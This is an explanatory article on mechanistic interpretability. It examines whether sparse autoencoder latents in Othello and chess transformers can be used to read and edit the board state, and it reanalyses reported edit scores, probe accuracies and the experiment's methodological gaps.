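# Reading and editing a model's represented state through sparse autoencoder features

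## What is being tested: reading a state and writing it back

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activations of another network to break them into parts a person can understand. It rewrites each activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

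Researchers hope that each direction in the dictionary stands for one thing the network keeps track of. For a network that continues a chess game from its list of moves, those things should include which piece stands on which square. This is part of the network's represented state, which is the set of facts about its input that it encodes in its activations. If the directions do work this way, a simple classifier should be able to read the state from the SAE's output, and someone who knows what to change in that output should be able to alter one fact without altering the others. Experiments can test this fairly easily, but the results need more careful interpretation because an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to the dictionary.

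### The residual stream and the linear probe

The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind present-day language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens (pieces of words in text, moves or squares in a game) and keeps one vector for each token position, which its layers update in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's embedding, which is the vector the model starts from, and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both take their input from the stream and add their output back to it:

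x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, and most editing experiments do the same. The added vector persists until a later layer removes it. The stream's individual coordinates need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A fact about the input may still correspond to a direction in the space, which researchers then have to find.

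Researchers usually read a model's state with a linear probe. They run the model on many inputs, save the activation vector x at one layer, label each vector with the right answer (say, whether a white knight stands on f3), and fit a matrix W so that softmax(Wx) predicts the answer. Each row of W is the weight vector for one possible answer, and the probe scores that answer by the dot product of the row with x. Probes are deliberately weak because a powerful classifier might work out the property itself from other information in the activation, and we would then learn little about the model from its success.

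Such probes are interesting because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent features as directions in activation space. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) takes three readings of the hypothesis from earlier work by Park and colleagues: that each concept has its own one-dimensional subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept's value, and that some vector changes the concept without disturbing others. Evidence for the second reading is easy to collect, but it does not provide the vector described in the third.

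### What a sparse autoencoder adds

Unlike a probe, which can find only what someone thought to label, an SAE needs no labels. It relies on a hypothesis about how models store information. A model may have far more facts to represent than its residual stream has dimensions. The chess model in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) has a 512-dimensional residual stream, but there are 64 × 12 = 768 facts of the form "this piece stands on this square". At most 32 are true at once, since a game starts with 32 pieces. When few facts are true at a time, a model can represent them with slightly overlapping directions and still distinguish them fairly well. This is called superposition, and the SAE is an attempt to undo it.

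In its standard form an SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so every entry of f(x) is zero or positive. Each entry is the activation of one latent, the unit of the SAE's code. Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction, a vector in the residual stream. The SAE multiplies this vector by the latent's activation and adds the result to the reconstruction x̂. The SAE has many more latents than the residual stream has dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 latents for their 512-dimensional stream.

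Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises x − x̂, the part of the activation that the SAE's output leaves out. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. The sum is a substitute for L0, the average number of latents active on one input, which has no useful gradient because it is a count. But penalising the sum also shrinks activations that ought to stay large. Gated SAEs avoid this by computing separately whether a latent is on and how strongly, and TopK SAEs by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest activations. None of these losses refers to chess pieces or any other concept, so any meaning the dictionary has arises because meaningful directions happen to compress the activations well.

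Some latents correspond to a piece on a particular square. Karvonen and colleagues found one that detects a knight on f3 belonging to the player to move. Another detects a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. This second latent is easy to interpret, but an experimenter can't use it alone to determine what stands on f3. A dictionary can therefore contain many intelligible concepts without matching the properties an experimenter wants to read.

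Suppose, though, that the lines do agree, with one latent for each fact. Reading the state then means looking at which latents are on, and writing to it is almost as simple. Raising latent j by an amount δ moves the reconstruction by exactly δ times that latent's decoder direction d_j and changes no other latent. If some other fact is read by a weight vector w, its score moves by δ(w · d_j), which is zero if w and d_j are at right angles. This is the whole argument for expecting few side effects. Its weak point is that more than 512 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions, so they can only come close. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) describes a training loss that encourages this by penalizing the dot products between decoder directions, a penalty that a standard SAE lacks.

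### Present, readable, used

Going from "the model represents the knight's position" to "we can edit that represented position" involves at least three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the activation. For a game model this is nearly worthless, because the list of moves already determines the board. Anyone with the rules and enough patience can compute the position from the raw input, and so can a sufficiently powerful probe. A stronger claim is that a linear readout finds the information. Now the model must have done the work of turning a list of moves into something like a board, provided that the same readout fails on the raw input or on an untrained network. (The check matters. Whether an Othello square is empty or full is already a linear function of the move list, so a linear probe for it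 proves nothing.)

Editing relies on the claim that changing the represented fact changes what the model does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a small construction to show why this does not follow from the readout. An early part of the network produces an activation, and a late part turns it into an output. The activation has two blocks. The first holds a perfect linear copy of the world, but the late part uses only the second. A probe on the activation therefore scores perfectly, even though editing the first block never changes the output. The problem can also arise in less contrived networks, because in a high-dimensional space some linear map will often pick out a simple aspect of the world that the model never uses.

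Only an intervention settles the matter. The same paper's example is a single neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation tracked whether the review was favourable. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the activation at different values.

### Why the experiments use board games

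Human readers had to judge whether the text from that network sounded positive. Edits to most concepts in natural language are even harder to judge. Nobody can write down the complete correct output of a model for which one fact has changed, so an experimenter can say at most that the result looks plausible.

In a board game, a reading of the model's represented state can be checked against the true position. A model trained only on lists of moves never sees a board, but a few lines of code can replay the moves and give the true position at every token. These positions provide labels for the probe without any annotators. The rules of the game also provide a way to check an edit. If the edit removes a bishop from the represented board, the rules determine exactly which moves should now be legal. Davis and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing chess. Chess also has enough depth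 to interest people who study reasoning, as in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), though editing experiments need only the legality of the next move. The drawback is that a game's concepts are few and known in advance, so results may not carry over to domains with many concepts that are not known in advance.

### The Othello experiments

The first experiments of this kind used Othello, which is simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Because one move can change squares all over the board, a model that predicts legal moves has to account for these changes.

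Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional stream on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and retrained the model. The retrained model still erred only 0.02% of the time on the ordinary test games, so memory of whole games cannot explain the low error rate.

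Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates between 20.4% and 23.1% depending on the layer, compared with at least 26.7% on a network with random weights. This was little better than the error rate of about 25% expected from a probe that distinguished full squares from empty ones but picked the colour at random, since about half the squares in the data are full. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%. They concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

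To edit the board, they held the probe's weights fixed and changed the activation x by gradient descent until the probe predicted the state they wanted for one chosen square. They did this only at the last token, but at every layer from the fourth on, because a single edit does not last. In one example they print, the layer after the first edit restored the disc to its old colour, and the change lasted only after repeated edits at later layers. To grade the edits, they took the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted false positives and false negatives. Half of their 2,000 test cases used edited boards that no legal game can reach, so the model cannot be relying on boards from its training data in those cases.

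Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity by changing the labels. Because the model predicts moves for both players in turn, they trained probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on the same model when the labels were black, white and empty. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so recovering its colour requires an exclusive-or of the relative label and whose turn it is, which no linear classifier can compute. The represented state was linear in variables that nobody had tried, which shows that a probe can fail because of the labels chosen for it.

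Nanda and colleagues made editing simpler too, replacing their predecessors' repeated gradient steps with one vector added at each layer, x' = x + αp, where p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square and α sets the strength. They also tried erasing a disc.

| Edit | Method | Average errors after the edit | Average errors with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards | Gradient steps through a nonlinear probe (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
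| Flip a disc, unreachable boards | Gradient steps through a nonlinear probe (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc | Adding a linear probe's direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a linear probe's direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 | 2.73 |

These are very good results, and they establish that the model uses the board state that the probes read. They are less informative about side effects, because the score measures only changes in legal moves. An edit could change the model's representation of a disc that doesn't affect any legal move without lowering the score. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changes to the other 63 squares but found no clear benefit.

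The model also uses more than the represented board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often arrives at the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its board is fully correct, which suggests some shortcut for crowded positions. Edits still worked at this stage, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 for no edit. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) also read the board linearly at about 99.4% accuracy, but they cite work by Vafa and colleagues showing that an Othello model trained on championship games can accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. They think a model can have a near-perfect readout and still rely on a good deal of memorised statistics.

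### The test

Both Othello teams worked directly on the residual stream, whereas the test of SAE features works through the SAE's dictionary. The experimenter collects activations x from positions where the true board is known, encodes them as latents f(x), and trains a linear probe on the latents to predict what stands on each square. This is an SAE-latent probe. Its weight vector w for a given fact, such as a black bishop on b7, has one entry per latent. Multiplying w by the decoder matrix gives u = W_dec w, a weighted sum of decoder directions with the same dimension as the residual stream. While the model runs, the experimenter scales u and subtracts it from the stream to remove the bishop, or adds it to place one, and then checks the model's output against the moves that are legal on the altered board. The baseline is an ordinary linear probe trained on x and used to edit the stream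 in the same way. If the latents match the model's own variables, the decoded edit should do at least as well as the baseline. In the chess model of Davis and colleagues it did far worse, but the test also assumes that the weights that best read a fact are the right ones for changing it, and in general they are not.

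## The chess experiment, step by step

Davis and colleagues trained their own chess model and tested the decoded edit on it alongside several other edits of the same size. Edits built from an ordinary linear probe usually made the model play as if a piece had left the board, while the decoded edits had almost no effect. The abstract's figure for the decoded edits, 41%, is easy to misread because an unedited model also scores 41%.

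### The model and its readouts

The model is a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The team trained it from scratch to predict the next token in 94 million games that people and bots played on the website Lichess in June 2023. Of its 72 tokens, 64 name the squares of the board, four name the piece that a pawn promotes to, and four are special markers. A move is written as the square a piece leaves followed by the square where it lands, so a knight's move from b1 to c3 becomes "b1" followed by "c3". On 120,000 held-out games, the model's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. Most of the exceptions came just after a pawn promotion, which occurs only about once in a thousand tokens.

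For each square at each layer, the researchers trained linear probes to choose among 13 classes, which were empty and the six piece types in each colour. They labelled the pieces white and black, whereas the Othello researchers had needed "mine" and "yours" to get a good linear readout. The colour labels worked because the researchers trained a separate probe for each phase of a move (White's starting square, White's landing square, the same two for Black, and promotions). In every phase except promotion, the same player is always to move, so "white" and "black" carry the same information as "mine" and "yours".

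In the preprint of the article, Davis and colleagues also trained one set of probes on colour alone and another on piece type alone. The weights for "white" plus the weights for "knight" came close to the direction that the full probe had found for "white knight", as one would expect if the model represented colour and type as separate directions and added them.

The researchers also wanted to know whether they could use the same edit vector wherever the same board occurs, since players can reach one position by many orders of moves. From 200,000 move sequences, they took the boards that at least ten sequences had reached and compared the residual-stream vectors within each group with pairs of vectors in general. Vectors for the same board were more alike at every layer, and the excess in cosine similarity grew from 0.04 at the embedding to 0.70 after the last layer. Davis and colleagues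 conclude that the model represents the board independently of the moves that led to it. However, some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the pieces, because sequences that reach the same board usually have the same length and often end with the same token, while two random sequences usually share neither.

The team then trained one gated SAE on the residual stream at each layer, using a billion tokens of further Lichess games. Each SAE has 12,288 latents, 16 times the dimension of the stream. Dictionaries of 2, 4 and 8 times the dimension gave noticeably poorer reconstructions. The final SAEs are very sparse, with a mean L0 of 14.35 and a range from 10.01 to 20.08. Their reconstructions look good by the usual measure, cosine similarity with the input, which averages 0.97. But when the researchers replaced the activation with its reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose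 by 0.25 on average, from about 0.94 to 1.19, and by 0.55 in the worst case. So the SAEs left out something the model uses, though these figures don't show whether it concerned the board.

### Five edits of equal length

In each edit in the main experiment, Davis and colleagues tried to remove one piece from one square by adding a vector u to the residual stream. They compared five ways of choosing u.

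| Edit | The vector u |
|---|---|
| Random | Random numbers from a normal distribution |
| Patch | The residual-stream vector from six tokens later in the same game |
| Linear probe | Minus the residual-stream probe's weights for that piece on that square |
| Decoded SAE-latent probe | Minus the SAE-latent probe's weights for that piece on that square, passed through the decoder |
| Decoded difference of mean latents | Minus the difference between the average latents with and without that piece on that square, passed through the decoder |

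The decoded SAE-latent probe is the edit that the test is about. The difference of mean latents uses the same SAE but needs no classifier. The researchers encoded positions from 10,000 games, averaged the latents over the positions where, say, a white bishop stood on c1, and subtracted the average over all the positions where it did not. (They did not try the same difference of means on the raw residual stream, so the comparison lacks one useful control.)

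The random vector and the patch show what other vectors of that length do. The patch is perhaps an odd choice, because it adds the later vector without removing the current one, which leaves the stream with a mixture of two positions. Six tokens also make three turns, barring promotions, so the two positions differ in which side is to move.

All five vectors go through the same scaling rule before they reach the model:

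x' = x + γu, where γ = η · ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ / ‖u‖

Dividing by ‖u‖ keeps only the vector's direction. LayerNorm, a standard transformer operation, then shifts and rescales the vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. Without the learned multipliers that usually follow, the resulting 768-dimensional vector has length √768, or about 27.7. The number η sets the strength of the edit. At the team's setting of 0.5, every edit moves the activation by about 13.9, whatever the piece, the layer or the kind of edit. The edits being compared therefore differ only in direction, so if the linear probe edit works and the decoded edit fails, the reason can't be that the linear probe produced a longer vector.

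The researchers chose 0.5 after trying a range of strengths. Much smaller values had little or no effect on the output, and values above 5 reduced it to nonsense. An earlier and more detailed sweep suggests that the good range is narrow. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, varied η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 over the first 25 moves of 500 games, using linear probe edits only. The best strength fell as the game went on, and they fitted its centre at move x with

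H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

This gives a strength of about 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second and almost exactly 0.3 from the fifth onward, so a fixed strength of 0.5 is somewhat too high for most of a game, even for the linear probe. At a well-chosen strength such as 0.3, the edited model put 92% of its probability on moves that were legal without the removed piece.

### One test case from start to finish

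A test case begins with an ordinary run of the model on the opening moves of a game. In an example that Davis and colleagues illustrate, White is to move and the model's most probable next token is c1, the start of a bishop move from c1 to h6. The researchers replay the game with chess software, which confirms that a white bishop stands on c1. That bishop is the piece they will remove, because in every test case they remove the piece the model was about to move.

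For the linear probe edit, the researchers take the "white bishop" weights from the probe for square c1. They reverse the vector's sign, scale it and add it to the residual stream during a second run on the same moves. The input still describes a game with the bishop on c1, but if the edit works, the model should continue as though the square were empty. In the example it does, and it now suggests moving the knight from g1 to f3.

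The score is the legal move probability mass (LMPM), a measure that Davis and colleagues introduced. Given the model's output probabilities y and some board B, it is

LMPM(y, B) = sum of y_v over every token v that forms part of a legal move on B

They compute the score for more than one board. On the original board, with the bishop still on c1, an unedited model should score nearly 1, and this one averages 0.997. They judge the edit by the score on the target board, which is the original board without the bishop. There, any probability left on c1 counts as illegal, as does any that the edit has moved onto empty squares or pieces that can't move.

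The researchers check the patched model's output against a third board, the real position six tokens later in the game. If the patch moves the model's represented state forward to that position, the output should be legal there.

The test is demanding because the removed piece is always the model's first choice, so doing nothing leaves a large share of the probability on an illegal token. It is also lenient, because an edit could get a full score by making the token "c1" less likely without changing the represented board. LMPM can't distinguish such an edit from one that removes the piece from the represented board. Like the Othello score, it can also miss side effects on the other pieces. The preprint's results include removals of the black king, which leave a position that can't occur in chess.

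### Turning one opening into another

A separate demonstration does better on the first of these points because it changes some pieces and examines how another behaves. The game opens with the Scandinavian Defence, in which White moves a pawn from e2 to e4 and Black moves one from d7 to d5. White can now capture the pawn on d5, and the model gives that move a 75.8% probability.

Davis and colleagues then edited the represented board so that Black had advanced the other central pawn. If W_s[p] stands for the linear probe's weights for a black pawn on square s, the vector is

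u = W_d7[p] + W_e5[p] − W_d5[p] − W_e7[p]

The two positive terms add black pawns on d7 and e5, and the two negative terms remove the black pawns on d5 and e7. On the resulting board, White's e4 pawn has no legal move because the black pawn on e5 blocks it and it has nothing to capture. The edited model assigns negligible probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

No term in this vector refers to e4, so the edit can't have worked by directly suppressing that token. The simplest explanation is that later layers read the position of Black's pawns from the directions the probe had found and computed White's options from it. This is only one example, however, and a legal output may still differ from what the model would produce on the real board. After 1.e4 e5, White's usual move in human games is the knight to f3, not a move of the d2 pawn. The researchers could have applied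 a stricter check than legality by comparing the edited output with the model's ordinary output for that opening.

Davis and Sukthankar found a similar pattern when they edited out White's own e4 pawn. The model had assigned that pawn 0.764 of its probability. After an edit at strength 1, it assigned 0.39 to the d2 pawn and 0.30 to the g1 knight.

### The scores

The main results come from two batches, one of 498,058 samples for the random, patch and linear probe edits and one of 403,848 for the two SAE edits. Davis and colleagues give these averages:

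| Edit | Board used for grading | Mean LMPM | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.997 | 0.016 |
| None | Target (piece removed) | 0.410 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe | Target (piece removed) | 0.888 | 0.19 |
| Patch | Original | 0.550 | 0.187 |
| Patch | Six tokens later | 0.620 | 0.182 |

The random edits barely changed the output, and the model's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time. With a linear probe edit of the same length, it stayed the same only 0.05% of the time. So the direction of the edit matters a great deal, and the model is not just fragile to any edit of that length. The patch did change the output, but the model then put far too much probability on illegal moves, judged by either board, as one might expect from a mixture of two positions with different players to move.

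The linear probe's 0.888 appears in the abstract as an 88% success rate, but it is an average share of probability, so the proportion of edits that succeeded may not be 88%. Most scores are near the top of the range, but with a standard deviation of 0.19, many edits could still have failed. In the preprint, Davis and colleagues report that, among 286,000 edits to black pieces, the results were worst for black queens on White's back rank, particularly on a1. They suspect this is related to promotion, because black pawns promote on that rank and the model handles promotions badly even without an edit.

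### Why 41% means almost nothing happened

An unedited model scores 0.410 on the target board because chess positions usually offer many legal moves. The model puts about 60% of its probability on the piece it is most likely to move and spreads the rest over other pieces. When the experimenter removes the most likely piece from the board, its moves become illegal, but the other 40% or so of the probability is still on legal moves. The model can therefore get this score without any information about the removal.

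The useful range of the score therefore runs from 0.410, where the edit has no effect, to about 0.997, which is the model's normal standard of legality. A simple calculation places the linear probe within it:

(0.888 − 0.410) / (0.997 − 0.410) = 0.478 / 0.587 ≈ 0.81

The linear probe edits closed about 81% of the gap. (The 0.888 and the 0.410 come from different batches, but the unedited model scores the same on the original board in both, so this should matter little.)

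The same calculation for the SAE edits needs their average scores, which Davis and colleagues describe only as slightly better than no edit, but the scores can be estimated from the paper's significance tests. Davis and colleagues compared each SAE edit with no edit in a one-sided Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. The p-values were 6.40 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the decoded SAE-latent probe and 7.19 × 10⁻⁶ for the decoded difference of mean latents, which correspond to differences of about 8.8 and 4.3 standard errors.

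Suppose that the 403,848 samples divide equally among the two SAE edits and the unedited control, which makes 134,616 in each group, and that every group has the control's standard deviation of 0.22. The standard error of a difference is then

0.22 × √(2 / 134,616) ≈ 0.00085

Multiplying by 8.8 and 4.3 gives gains of about 0.0075 and 0.0037. The decoded SAE-latent probe would have raised the average score from 41.0% to just under 41.8%, and the difference of mean latents would have raised it to about 41.4%. If each group instead contained all 403,848 samples, the gains would be even smaller.

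By this estimate, the better of the two SAE edits closed about 1.3% of the gap, compared with 81% for the linear probe. The tiny p-values reflect the size of the sample, and Davis and colleagues say that the improvement is too small to be useful. The linear probe mostly worked and the SAE edits had almost no effect, but a reader who sees 88% beside 41% in the abstract could think the SAE method works about half as well. The SAE edits' scores are also not evidence that the edits damaged the model. They are what one would expect if the edits had barely changed the model's behavior, as was the case with random edits of the same length.

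### The best layers for reading and for editing

A decoded edit can only write what the probe can read from the latents, so low readout accuracy could explain a failed edit even if the decoder works well. The table lists the readout accuracies alongside the results of linear probe edits at each layer. Those edit results appear in the preprint but not in the journal article.

| Layer | Linear probe accuracy | SAE-latent probe accuracy | Effect of linear probe edits |
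|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.78 | – | Very little |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.77 | Very little |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.78 | Beginning to appear |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 | Strong |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | Strong |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.78 | Strong |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.79 | Strong |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.81 | Strong |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | Declining |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.87 | Declining |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Declining |
| 11 | 0.93 | 0.87 | Declining |
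| 12 | 0.94 | 0.87 | Declining |

The embedding row is the natural baseline because no layer has processed the input yet, so the probe has access only to the latest token and its place in the sequence. It still classifies 78% of squares correctly, since many squares are empty and pieces in the opening tend to be where they started. An accuracy of 0.78 therefore reflects hardly any information about the particular game.

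From layer 3 to layer 7, where the linear probe edits work best, the SAE-latent probe scores between 0.78 and 0.81, at most three percentage points above the embedding baseline. The ordinary linear probe on the same activations is 12 to 17 points above it. The SAE-latent probe had found very little information about the board at these layers, so edits using its weights could write very little. It does best at layer 10, with 0.88, but by then even edits from a good probe have begun to lose their effect. No layer has both a good readout from the latents and a good place to edit. The poor readout could be due to what the SAEs discarded or how the probe used what was left.

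(Davis and colleagues write that the SAE-latent probes mostly did worse than the embedding-only probe. Their own accuracies don't bear this out. Only layer 1 falls below 0.78, layers 2 to 5 equal it, and the rest exceed it.)

The ordinary linear probe shows a milder form of the same mismatch. Its accuracy peaks at layers 7 and 8 and stays at or above 0.93 through the final layer, but its edits become less effective after layer 7. Davis and colleagues explain that an edit can come too early, before the model has encoded the fact, or too late, after other layers have already used it. They recommend editing at the layer where the model first establishes the fact, and they expect this to work in other transformers, though the layer will differ. The explanation is plausible. The late decline is also some evidence that the edits do more than suppress an output token, since suppression should work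 best near the output. The scaling rule may also contribute to the decline. It gives each edit roughly the same length at every layer, but the residual stream usually grows longer as layers add to it, so a late edit may be smaller in proportion.

Whatever the cause, high probe accuracy does not guarantee that a layer is a good place to intervene. Someone who picked the layer for an SAE edit by probe accuracy alone would choose layer 10 in this model, which is outside the range where the known good edits work best.

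### Details that could change the reading

The article doesn't make clear how the researchers pooled the layers in the SAE comparison. They report one average for no edit and one p-value for each SAE edit, with no breakdown by layer. If they pooled every layer, the result could hide a modest success at one or two of them. It is also unclear how they pooled the layers for the linear probe's score of 0.888. If edits at the embedding and at layer 1 left the score near 0.41, edits at the other eleven layers would have to average about 0.975 to produce that mean. This is hard to reconcile with a weak effect at layer 2 and a decline after layer 7. The average may cover only some of the layers, or the researchers may have edited several layers in the same run. A fair comparison needs the same layers, edited and averaged in the same way, for both the SAE and the probe.

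The decoding step is also ambiguous. Davis and colleagues write that the SAE decodes the probe's weights, which could mean W_dec w or W_dec w + b_dec, where W_dec is the decoder's matrix and b_dec is its bias vector. Only the first makes sense as a direction for one piece on one square, because the bias is the same for every piece and square. With the bias included, the scaling rule would shrink the whole sum to the standard length, and a large bias could make up most of the result. The difference of mean latents has the same problem if the researchers subtracted before decoding, but the bias cancels if they decoded each mean first.

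The researchers don't say whether they tuned the edit strength, η, separately for the SAE edits or reused the 0.5 that suited the linear probe. Suppose a decoded edit has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction that removes the piece. At strength 0.5, it would move the activation along that direction only as far as a perfect edit of strength 0.1, which may well be too little to have any effect. A stronger edit might succeed, or the 96% of its squared length that lies in other directions might ruin the output first. Testing a range of strengths for each type of edit would settle this and take little effort.

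Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment will also find an apparent inconsistency in the token positions. Davis and colleagues tested every fifth position from 5 to 35. Four of these seven positions are odd and three are even, and a turn normally takes two tokens, so roughly half of the tests should fall in the middle of a turn. The next token there is a landing square, which usually has no piece to remove. Yet they describe the cases they discarded for this reason as rare. They may have counted positions differently. The code, the model and the SAEs are public, so a reader can check this and the treatment of the bias.

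The researchers attribute the SAE result to the SAEs learning the wrong units, and they doubt that information lost to sparsity is the main cause. They argue that because the training objective rewards reconstruction and contains nothing about chess, an SAE will combine unrelated pieces and squares in one latent whenever that reduces reconstruction error. They do not report examining the latents directly to support this.

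## Checking whether the latents carry the state

In the chess experiment, the probe on the latents recovered far less of the board than the ordinary probe did, so the decoded edits could write little board information into the model. Such a gap can show up before any editing, so experimenters should check for it first and explain it before going on.

### What a probe on the latents can read

An SAE rebuilds an activation as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, where f is the vector of latent activations. Suppose that a linear probe with weights w reads some fact from the reconstruction x̂. Its score is

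w · x̂ = w · (W_dec f + b_dec) = (W_decᵀ w) · f + w · b_dec

The last term is the same for every input. A probe on the latents with weights W_decᵀ w and a bias equal to that constant therefore gives the same scores. For a probe with 13 classes, this holds for each row of weights. So the best linear probe on the latents is at least as good as the best one on the reconstruction. It may be better, because the latents far outnumber the dimensions of the stream, and most weight vectors on the latents don't have the form W_decᵀ w.

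The original activation is the reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, x = x̂ + e, which gives

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

If e added nothing useful to the score, the probe on x would work on x̂ too, and so would its translation to the latents. When a well-trained latent probe does worse than a probe on x, the missing information must therefore lie in e. (This applies to information that a linear probe can use. A more powerful classifier might still recover the fact from x̂.)

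Davis and colleagues attribute their low readout accuracy to SAEs combining unrelated pieces and squares in one latent, but such combinations don't by themselves prevent a linear readout. If one latent fires for a knight on f3 with a pawn on e4, and another for a knight on f3 without that pawn, a probe can add the two to detect the knight. Combined latents might well spoil an edit, but the low readout accuracy needs another explanation. Either the reconstruction lost much of the information about the board or the latent probes fitted badly.

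### Lost information or a badly fitted probe

The probe on the latents may fit badly. For each square, a 13-class probe has 9,984 weights on the chess model's residual stream and 159,744 on the latents. A weight gets a training signal only when its latent is active. About 14 of the 12,288 latents are active at a time, so the average latent is active on 0.12% of tokens, or about 117 times in 100,000 positions, and many are active far less often. Training settings that work for the residual-stream probe could leave the latent probe undertrained, or let it memorise the few examples of each rare latent.

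The cleanest control is a third probe, trained on x̂ with the same data and settings as the probe on x. Both inputs have 768 dimensions, so input size can't explain a difference in their scores. A probe on the latents can do at least as well as the probe on x̂, because multiplying the x̂ probe's weights by W_decᵀ gives latent weights with identical accuracy. If a probe trained directly on the latents does worse on held-out games, the problem is in how it was trained.

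| Probe on x̂ | Probe on the latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the probe on x | Close to the probe on x | The latents carry the fact |
| Close to the probe on x | Much worse | The latent probe fitted badly |
| Much worse | Equally bad | The SAE left the fact out |
| Much worse | Close to the probe on x | The latents carry the fact, but the decoder doesn't write it back |

Someone who finds the last pattern should distrust any decoded edit, however well the latent probe reads.

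Probing e alone also helps, but the score is easy to misread. If an SAE reproduces every feature at 90% of its proper size, the error contains every feature at 10%, and a linear probe can decode the faint copy as easily as a strong one. A high score on e therefore doesn't show that x̂ lacks the fact. A low score on e doesn't show that x̂ has it either, since x̂ and e may contain distortions that cancel only when the two are added.

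The experimenter should then vary the regularisation (the penalty on large weights) and the amount of training data. If held-out accuracy is still rising at the largest amount of data, the probe has not reached its maximum accuracy. A probe that is accurate on the training games but not on new ones has overfitted. Low accuracy on both may mean that the fact is absent, the penalty is too strong or the training was too short. The probe on x̂ helps distinguish these explanations.

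### Fourteen latents and thirty-two pieces

The chess SAEs probably lose information, because a game starts with 32 pieces and the SAEs use only about 14 latents at a time. If each active latent stood for one piece on one square, about 18 pieces would have no latent. Some of the active latents presumably also code other things, such as the latest token.

An SAE can use fewer latents at the start of a game by storing the usual opening position in its bias vector and using latents only for departures from it. This soon stops being enough, because every move changes at least two squares. By the 35th token, the last that Davis and colleagues tested, the players have made about 17 moves in total. Some moves undo or repeat earlier changes, but there can easily be more than 14 departures to record. The SAE must then either use latents that each represent a configuration of several pieces or leave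 some departures out.

There are about 2 × 10⁴⁶ ways to choose 14 latents from 12,288, so the latents have enough capacity in bits. But the reconstruction is a sum of fixed vectors, one per active latent, so a linear probe can read 32 pieces from 14 vectors only if each vector supplies more than two pieces on average. This is feasible in the opening, since thousands of games share the same arrangements of pawns and knights. Later the pieces scatter, and no dictionary of this size can have a latent for every common grouping. The accuracy of the latent probe should therefore fall further behind that of the ordinary probe as the game goes on. Plotting both accuracies against the move number would test this.

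*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses the same problem theoretically. It derives the gap between the loss an SAE minimises and the loss for recovering the true features, and shows that the gap vanishes when those features are extremely sparse. In chess, at most about 4% of the piece-on-square facts are true at once, and the theory doesn't establish whether this is sparse enough. The chess SAEs activate only 0.12% of their latents, so their codes are far sparser than the set of facts describing the board.

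### Why good reconstruction scores don't rule this out

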